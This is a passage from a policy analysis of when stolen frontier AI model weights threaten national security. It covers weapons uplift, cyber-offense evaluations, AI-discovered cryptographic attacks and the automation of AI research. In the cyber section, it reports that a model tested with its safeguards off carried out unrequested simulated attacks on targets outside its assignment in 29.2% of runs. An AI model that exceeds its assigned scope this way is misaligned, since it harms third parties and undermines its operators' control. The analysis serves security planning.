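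The laboratory trial supports this objection. The participants had free materials, a working laboratory and unlimited attempts, but about 19 in 20 failed to complete the central sequence. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 the model o3 was already outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model can therefore do very well on written questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory.

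Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. A real attacker would also have to find the materials and set up the laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants. Anthropic's planning teams likewise found Mythos 5 least helpful with acquisition and production.

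There are three good replies to the objection. One is that practical skill was less of a barrier than the researchers had expected. They thought beginners would struggle to grow cells without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The participants did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences. That is a failure of the models' analysis, which may be easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. By June 2026 Mythos 5 was beating nine in ten human specialists at predicting the properties of unfamiliar RNA sequences, a different task that requires similar analysis.

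Another reply is that AI systems now do more than give advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can do some biological design work by themselves, which lets people use specialised tools they could not have used before. Agents also let experts test and refine many more designs. In some early projects, an AI system has planned the experiments while people did the physical work, and GovAI thinks machines may eventually do that work too. Automated laboratories would weaken the objection considerably, but most groups that might misuse a stolen model don't have them.

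The objection applies mainly to beginners. A well-funded programme already has laboratories, supplies and trained staff, so a lack of specialised knowledge may well be what holds it back. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the model helped users more when they had more expertise. The trial of 153 beginners therefore provides very little evidence of what a government laboratory could do with the same model.

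### Who gains from a theft

The people who most need help with known weapons are the least able to steal a model. A lone extremist with a science degree is an OC1 or OC2 attacker on RAND's scale and could not get past a developer with even moderately good security. Such a person would probably get the weights only if an insider, a criminal gang or a government took them first. Security that stops insiders and criminal gangs would therefore keep the weights from many people who would never attempt a theft.

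A state with its own chemical or biological weapons programme already employs people who know how to make the established weapons, so a model that could bring a science graduate up to their level would add almost nothing. Novel weapons are different because even a large programme has few world-leading specialists. A model that could replace one of them, or greatly speed up the others' work, might let the programme attempt things it otherwise couldn't.

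Many analysts ask developers to secure a model against criminals, terrorists and insiders once it can help with known weapons, and against states only once it can help with novel ones. Anthropic takes a similar approach. For Mythos 5 it kept its existing ASL-3 security controls and did not claim they would stop a leading intelligence service. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

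This division of labour has two weaknesses. First, some hostile states have no serious weapons programme, so even help with known weapons could be valuable to them. Second, developers can't quickly build security that would stop a leading state. A developer that waits for clear evidence that a model has reached CB-2 will already be holding that model on servers that such a state could break into. Mythos 5 is so close to the threshold that work on that protection needed to start before its release.

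## Offensive cyber capability

Someone who steals a model to help make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and people with practical skill, but a cyberattack needs none of these, so a model that can run commands on a computer can in principle carry out the whole attack. In 2026 this ability became the leading criterion in arguments about weight theft. It figures in the US government's licence order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and in the benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created.

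Intelligence services would benefit most directly from a stolen model. They already break into foreign networks, so they could use it without starting a new programme. It would also ease a shortage of staff, because the specialists in RAND's top categories take years to train and can each work on only a few targets at once. A thief can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, and a few hundred copies looking for software flaws need far less computing power than a chatbot with millions of users.

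The developer would also be unable to monitor the stolen model, so it could not cut off the thief's access or warn the victims of an intrusion.

A model that is good at intrusion could help steal its successor. The Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI employees' accounts with models that anyone could buy. A state with a stronger model and no filters could try the same against the company that built that model.

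A model's cyber ability is also easier to test than its ability to help people make weapons. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so biology testers rely on written plans and harmless substitutes. Cyber testers can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and measure how far it gets.

### How far the models get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to gaining full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A few weeks later, OpenAI's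 GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds twice could have a rate from about 3% to 56%. The simulated network was also an easier target than most real ones, because nobody was watching for intruders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that these models can take over a small, poorly defended network once they are inside it, but they don't show that the models could do the same to a bank or a defence ministry.

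AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of that trend. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work.

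If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is five months ahead can handle tasks about 2.1 times as long. If the doubling takes eight months, a model with the same lead can handle tasks only 1.5 times as long. Faster progress therefore makes the newest model more valuable to a thief, although that model also falls behind sooner.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In the framework's 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had first applied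 the level below, "High", in February, as a precaution.

OpenAI was rating its own product, and a company may like to advertise how powerful its models are, so the designation is weaker evidence than an outside test. But the rating also led OpenAI to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and make the public version refuse advanced requests. Anyone who stole the weights would get abilities that almost none of OpenAI's customers have.

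Later in September, AISI published a test of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, which is roughly the condition a stolen copy would be in. The model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A thief might therefore find a stolen copy hard to control, and an attack the thief didn't order could expose the theft.

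### What anyone can already download

How much a theft adds to the thief's capability depends on how well the best open-weight model does the same task. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the network once in ten attempts. The leading closed model in the comparison averaged 28.5 steps.

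Measured by average steps, Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 had when Anthropic released it in February. If the two tests ran under similar conditions, open-weight models were about five months behind in cyber capability, which is within the range of the general estimates.

The single completion may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then after n attempts:

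Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Kimi K3's success rate of 10%, an attacker needs 22 attempts for about a 90% chance of success, compared with seven at Mythos Preview's original rate of 30%. On this network, a criminal group that could make three times as many attempts would gain little by stealing Mythos Preview. Against a real organisation, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the more reliable model would be worth more than this calculation implies.

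In September Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had Mythos-class abilities. If so, open-weight developers took about five months to match the model Anthropic announced in April, which agrees with the estimate from Kimi K3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its claim is weaker evidence than AISI's test.

If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, T in the hazard formula is zero for Mythos Preview, and stealing it would no longer add to the cyber danger. China would gain nothing from the theft, since a Chinese company built GLM-5.3. If open-weight models stay five to seven months behind, however, none will match Astra until between February and April 2027, so a thief who took Astra in December 2026 would have two to four months in which almost nobody else had such a model. Stealing an unreleased successor would give the thief a longer head start.

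This makes it hard to set a fixed cyber threshold. A rule requiring state-level protection for any model able to finish AISI's network would have applied only to Mythos Preview in April, but by July it would also have applied to Kimi K3, which its developer gives away.

### The encryption warning of 2 December

A software flaw is a mistake in a particular program, but many programs use encryption that relies on the same mathematical problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly. If a model found a quick solution to one of them, every program that relied on that problem would be at risk, even if its code had no mistakes.

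On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It called this a "significant threat" alongside quantum computers, but named no companies or algorithms. In a joint statement on the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to those systems.

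Two sets of findings were already public. The earlier dates from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used encryption cipher, but did not threaten the full version. Neither affected any system in use. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) called the two results very different in quality. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

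The other set, which Anthropic published on 30 November, concerns methods that governments have already adopted. Older systems such as RSA rely on the difficulty of problems like splitting a huge number into its prime factors, which a large quantum computer could solve. The American standards body NIST has therefore issued "post-quantum" replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

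*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means the time it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected.

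As a simplified example, suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ operations for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)². If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the old attack needs 2¹⁰²⁴ times as many operations, while the new one needs 2²¹, or about two million, times as many. Making the lattice larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had thought.

The example leaves out the enormous constants in the real formula. At the sizes now in use, the new attack needs far more computation than the old ones, which were already impractical. It also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on the "unstructured" lattices that some slower systems use. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, but it expects the attack to improve and wants NIST to standardise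 alternatives that don't depend on the same mathematics.

The NSA's warning was probably about a different discovery from Anthropic's. A US official said so, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed on "something" and that it was "a big deal".

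The NSA's technical guidance is a further clue. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it leaves the lattice standards unchanged but tells operators of national security systems to find and remove several older methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The government does not currently approve any of these methods for such systems, and the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken them. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the older methods or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result.

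The first explanation fits the guidance better, because an agency that no longer trusted lattices would be unlikely to tell everyone to adopt them faster. But the guidance also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, so the NSA evidently doesn't think large RSA keys have failed. Perhaps the discovery makes some older methods easier to attack without making an attack practical, but that is a guess until somebody publishes the details.

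The two statements differ in tone because they deal with different timescales. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition "immediately", and that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Some of the equipment can't change its encryption after it leaves the factory, so a device bought in 2026 could still be using a weak method many years later. For ordinary users, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach".

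Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

### Why a code-breaking method is a different kind of secret

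A list of unknown software flaws loses its value quickly. Each flaw affects only certain programs, and the software's maker can fix it with a single update. Each use also risks revealing the flaw, because the intruder has to interact with the victim's machine.

A method for breaking encryption is harder to detect and fix. A spy who has recorded encrypted messages can decode them without touching the victim's network, so the victim may never learn that anyone has read them. Replacing the broken encryption means changing it in every device that uses it. The June executive order on encryption gave agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2031 for signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. Otto describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. Even if agencies meet the earlier date, the change will take about four years.

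The method also works on messages sent before anyone discovered it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca summed up this danger in an inequality. Let S be the number of years that data must stay secret, M the years until new encryption is in place, and B the years until the adversary can break the old kind. Some of the data is exposed if:

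S + M > B

Suppose an adversary records all of a defender's encrypted traffic. If the data must stay secret for S years, moving to new encryption takes M years, and the current encryption will be broken in B years, then roughly S + M − B years of recorded traffic will still be sensitive when the break arrives. If S is 10, M is 4 and B is 12, that is two years of traffic. If a model theft cuts B to 6, it is eight years, four of them from before the theft. Defenders can shorten M, but they can't take back traffic that someone has already recorded.

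If AI developers discover a code-breaking algorithm, a government might want them to keep it secret until most systems have changed their encryption. The developers would then have to protect the method, which may fit in a short paper. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that such algorithms may be vulnerable to theft, since outsiders have recently shown that AI companies can be hacked.

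A thief could also use the weights of the model that found the method to look for it again. The search may not be expensive. Mythos Preview worked on one of the July results for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of about $100,000, according to Willison (2026). The people involved mostly told it not to give up and to find something worth publishing. A thief might not repeat the discovery, but would know from the NSA's announcement that there was something to find.

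Under the advantage test, the theft could harm the victim's state in two ways. The NSA collects foreign signals as well as protecting American ones, so a method known only to the United States could also be a source of intelligence. A rival that stole it could read American messages and would know which of its own systems to change.

However, secrecy makes the problem harder to solve. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer and member of CIRG, wants AI companies to give academic researchers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. This would help defenders judge which methods are still safe, but more people could then leak a discovery.

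The value of a stolen cryptographic attack depends on the hardware it needs. A thief who stole the November attack on lattices before Anthropic published it would have gained almost nothing, because the attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. An attack that ran on existing data centres would be one of the most valuable things an intelligence service could steal.

### Patches, defenders and existing hackers

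A stolen model would probably be less useful for ordinary hacking than the test results suggest, partly because defenders can use the same model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Those companies would still have the model after a theft. Defenders also have access to their own source code and can start work before a release.

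How much it helps for defenders to have their own copy of the model depends on the share of flaws they find and the share of machines that get the fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model can find 1,000 flaws, defenders have already found 800 of them, and 70% of machines have the fixes. The thief can use 200 flaws on every machine and the other 800 on 30% of machines. That is equivalent to 440 flaws that work on every machine, so the defenders have removed a little over half of the stolen model's value. If every machine had the fixes, the thief would be left with 200 usable flaws.

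Installing a fix often takes longer than producing it. In its December guidance, the NSA tells operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, which suggests there are many such systems. Factories, hospitals and power companies may keep old equipment for decades. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, so operators who are slow to install it may be in more danger after its release than before.

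Another objection is that most intruders don't need unknown software flaws. Human error causes most data breaches, according to IBM figures that Paoletto cites. In July the NSA and its partners warned of a Russian state-supported campaign that used phishing, or tricking people with fake messages, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. If a simple trick works, a model that is better at finding flaws adds little. In a September notice in its *Press Releases & Statements*, the agency also promotes basic precautions as effective against AI-assisted attackers.

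Attackers have relied on phishing partly because finding new software flaws was expensive, but this may not hold for long. CISA presents its review of software weaknesses in 2024 and 2025 as a baseline from before AI tools for finding flaws become widespread, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a bulletin for American credit union regulators. A model that made finding flaws cheap would change attackers' choices, and it could also write the phishing messages.

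The best-defended targets, such as government agencies that train their staff and install updates promptly, have already closed the easy routes, so an attacker needs better methods. These agencies also hold the secrets that matter most to a rival state.

The objection that states already have skilled hackers applies most to the states that could most easily steal a model. As far as anyone knows, China got into American telecommunications networks without a stolen frontier model, and in August the NSA and the FBI warned of another China-linked group that was targeting military systems and critical infrastructure. A stolen model would mainly help a state with such skilled hackers to attack more organisations at once, including many that are not worth a specialist's time today. The state's own companies may soon have models that offer the same benefit, so the theft would give it a few months'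 head start.

A smaller state or a criminal group would gain skill as well as scale from a stolen model, because it has few specialists. It is also less able to steal the weights, and it can download a model like Kimi K3 instead. Theft by such a group is most dangerous in the months after a major new model appears and before an open-weight model matches it. Security that stops criminals and insiders would prevent most of these thefts. Stopping the strongest states takes SL4 or SL5. The cyber case for paying for that level of security is strongest for models like Astra, which are well ahead of any downloadable model, and for any model that can find new ways to break encryption.

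## Research automation and general economic or military advantage

A stolen model could matter to a state even if it were no help with weapons or hacking. The broadest criterion for treating a theft as a national security problem covers any model that can do most skilled work or speed up AI research. A government could use such a model to design engines, plan supply routes, analyse intelligence and build a better model. The argument for this criterion is that these uses, though none is an emergency on its own, together help decide which state is richer and better armed.

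### Where its advocates draw the line

The best-known argument that stolen weights will become a serious problem once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he described AGI only as "systems that are genuinely incredibly powerful". He wrote that stolen weights weren't yet a serious problem, because taking GPT-4 without the methods behind it "doesn't do that much for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

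Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model able to do an AI researcher's job "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion", when AI systems begin to improve AI faster and faster. In his view, China could set the copies to work at once, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. He thought that even a few months' lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be militarily decisive. He also thought that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make such systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would push both states to skip precautions.

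Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define a similar threshold more precisely in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their threshold is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than people doing research with AI's help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

The two works recommend different security policies. Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no outside connection, government vetting of staff and constant test attacks by the NSA, which together roughly amount to SL5. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that security could keep out a superpower, and they would protect weights mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against rival superpowers they rely on deterrence, in which each state knows that the others would sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI.

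Gekker and colleagues state the criterion more loosely, warning that a hostile state with stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and worsen races between countries. By most estimates the American lead over China is only months, so no theft today could directly erase years of it. A theft could do so only if the lead first grew much larger, or if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research.

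A 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes that second argument. It singles out unreleased models built to automate a company's own research, and suggests that stealing them could give China "long-term technological parity". Such a theft would also bring what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the "generative advantage" of a stolen research method, because the thief could use the model to build its successors.

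### How faster research changes the value of a theft

In the earlier estimate of a thief's total gain, ½rL², the thief's advantage falls to zero after L months because its engineers keep working at their old pace.

Suppose instead that the stolen model multiplies the thief's rate of progress by s, from r points a month to s × r. Without the theft, the thief's own models would have given it the same speed-up, but only L months later, once they were equally capable. The theft therefore adds L months of faster research. In each of those months the thief gains an extra (s − 1) × r points, and it keeps them:

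Lasting gain = (s − 1) × r × L

With r at 1.25 points a month, L at 4 months and s at 2, the thief gains 5 points on the day of the theft. The gain falls to 2.5 points after two months, as the thief's own models catch up with the stolen one, then rises to a lasting gain of 5 points by the fourth month. Over the first year, the gain totals 55 point-months, compared with 10 if research doesn't speed up.

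The lasting gain depends heavily on s. If the stolen model makes research only 20% faster, the gain is 1 point. If it makes research ten times faster, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, the gain is 45 points, or three years of progress at the present rate.

The victim's country also has the model, so its research speeds up too. If the model doubles the pace of research (s = 2) and there is no theft, the country's lead would grow from 5 points to 10 while the rival waited for an equal model. With the theft, the lead stays at 5 points, which is two months of progress at the faster pace instead of four. Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish is therefore too strong if the thief continues from its own best model, but it would be right if the thief could keep training the stolen model and had the chips to match the Americans' pace.

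The same numbers can be used to estimate how much inconvenience good security is worth. Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off doing research at 90% of full speed than at full speed with secrets that rivals steal immediately. In the example, a 10% slowdown would set the leader back 0.25 points a month, so one theft would do as much damage as 20 months of the slowdown.

The speed-up s probably wouldn't stay fixed. It might grow as models improve, but research problems might also get harder as the easy ones run out. The calculation helps identify which facts matter, and the most important is how much AI actually speeds up research.

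### How much research the models do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures in its R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

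To build the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The method is systematic, but Claude was in effect grading its own contribution.

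In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the making of future models. However, the share of work done by AI doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, since its own work takes time and somebody has to check it.

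OpenAI made a comparable claim in a September post, *Research acceleration*. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

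The best figure for s would be the change in the overall pace of progress. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that pace. A METR analysis published in November, based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace might well increase further.

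These two findings may be compatible, because a company can speed up for reasons other than AI. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to a stock market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

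| Anthropic's figures | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Mint |
| Share that Claude does fully autonomously | Not given | None (August 2026) | Mint |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | More than 45 times (third quarter of 2026) | The Decoder; Rai |
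| Speed of AI development, compared with a year earlier | Not given | About 2 times (November 2026) | ETV Bharat, on METR's analysis |

The two code figures come from different documents, so Anthropic may not have counted code the same way in both. Even so, a 45-fold rise in code alongside a doubling of pace suggests that writing code was not the main limit on research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which covers a June report from Anthropic, describes the time people need to review code as one bottleneck.

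All of these figures are at least partly self-reported. METR reached its own conclusions, but from data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys.

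Based on the available figures, no model has reached intelligence recursion. For Anthropic, s is probably between 1 and 2, though nobody has measured it well. A thief's s could be quite different.

### Whether the thief has the chips

A thief needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips to run the experiments they design. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, includes this condition in its definition of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can build its own successor "given enough compute".

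Using AI models as researchers is already expensive. Anthropic calculated that by April 2026 its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, would cost more per month than its staff, excluding stock compensation. That figure rose more than 250-fold between January and September. A thief would pay less, because it would have to cover chips and electricity but not Anthropic's profit margin.

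About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If one server could run 50 of them (an invented figure), they would need 600 servers, twice as many as four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 to train a model, according to 80,000 Hours. A leading state could almost certainly obtain that many. Computing power for experiments is harder to supply, because testing a new training method often means training a model with it, and a promising result on a small model may not hold for a large one.

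China's chip shortage would slow these experiments. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If the shortage limited s to 1.2 for Chinese developers, the lasting gain in the example would be 1 point rather than 5.

But China has ways around the shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, its companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just below the export limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A thief using rented chips would have to put the stolen weights in someone else's data centre, where the owner or an American agency might notice them.

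Distillation is a more promising way around the limit. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, which is like giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. A thief with the weights could ask the model unlimited questions, with no account for the developer to block, and record everything it calculated, including reasoning that the developer hides from customers. The Cipher Brief describes how a rival could use a stolen model this way to train smaller, cheaper ones. The stolen model could be valuable for this purpose even if it were too expensive to serve to millions of people.

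Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome the limit by building faster. He thought it might be able to build a 100-gigawatt data centre much more easily than the United States could. He may be right about power and construction, but China would still need the chips. For the next few years, the chip shortage is a strong reason to doubt that one theft would let China match American research.

The shortage is an even bigger obstacle for other thieves. North Korea could use a stolen model to hack banks, but it could not run a competitive AI research programme. However, it could sell the weights to a state that can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this point about stolen methods, and it applies equally to stolen weights.

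### Slow adoption

The economic version of the criterion has a different weakness. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will affect the economy in much the same way as electricity or the internet did, with the effects depending more on how quickly organisations change the way they work than on how good the newest model is. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they saw large gains, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too.

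If they are right, a stolen model is worth little to most of the thief's economy. Suppose a hospital needs three years to change its procedures so that AI can handle its paperwork. It will use whatever model is available then. Having the best American model four or six months early would make no difference, especially since the hospital could already download one nearly as good.

Armies also have to buy equipment, write procedures and train people before a new tool changes how they fight. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, and concludes that it would probably use stolen ones too. This use is good evidence that the Chinese military wants such models, but weak evidence that a slightly better one would change the military balance.

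Economic harm to the victim's country is easier to show, but it doesn't distinguish AI models from other trade secrets. The same article cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. If a model cost $500 million to develop, that would be less than 0.1% of the total. Its theft might cost more in lost sales, but so might the theft of the design for a new drug or aircraft engine. If harm to the economy were enough, many ordinary thefts of trade secrets would also be national security cases.

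One reply is that a model able to do a remote employee's whole job would need much less reorganisation, because a company could instruct it as it would a new member of staff. That is a good reason to set the general threshold at replacing skilled workers rather than assisting them. The published figures suggest that Anthropic's models do not yet replace its own researchers, although the company has more experience of using them than almost anyone.

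The objection that organisations adopt AI slowly is much weaker for AI research. A Chinese AI company that already uses coding agents could switch them to a stolen model fairly quickly if it had the chips. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. Intelligence services could also move quickly, since a small group of analysts can use a model without changing the rest of the organisation.

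Experts still disagree about how much difference automating research will make. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The first group could cite the doubling of Anthropic's pace, and the second could cite how much smaller that gain was than the increase in code.

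### A threshold that anyone can declare crossed

Biology and cyber testers can at least check whether a model completes a particular task. "Genuinely incredibly powerful" could describe GPT-6 Astra today, or no model yet built, depending on who is judging. A government that wanted control over an AI company could therefore declare the threshold crossed at almost any time, and a company that wanted to avoid the cost of SL5 could keep denying it.

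Companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", which makes the company more attractive to them. In its safety reports, it has to decide whether that same acceleration has become dangerous, and concluding that it has could be expensive. Both kinds of statement can be true, but outsiders have reason to discount each a little.

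Full autonomy is a much clearer threshold, because a model either needs people to do AI research or it doesn't. But it comes very late, so a developer that waited for it would have the same problem as one that waited for clear evidence of CB-2. Aschenbrenner thinks weight security that could stop a state would take years to build, since it needs new hardware and differently designed data centres. AL4 would come earlier, but the share of work at that level rises gradually, and there is no obvious reason to set the threshold at 26% rather than 50%.

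A threshold based on measured speed-up seems the most practical compromise. A government could, for example, require state-level protection once outside evaluators found that AI had doubled a developer's pace of research for six months. The measured speed-up would correspond to s in the calculation, and the rule would give some warning before full autonomy. The evaluators would need to separate the effect of AI from that of additional staff and chips. METR's analysis shows that this is difficult even with access to internal data. The rule would also overstate the danger from a thief with few chips, because the evaluators would be measuring the developer's speed-up rather than the thief's.

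The public would also have trouble checking the result. McCandlish said that Anthropic removed details from METR's report partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Evidence that a model has crossed the threshold may therefore need almost as much protection as the model.

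## How AI developers match security to capability

AI developers hold the weights and decide how well to guard them, so they have had to turn these arguments into rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In most of them, the developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a science graduate make a known weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards against misuse by customers and stronger security against theft. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

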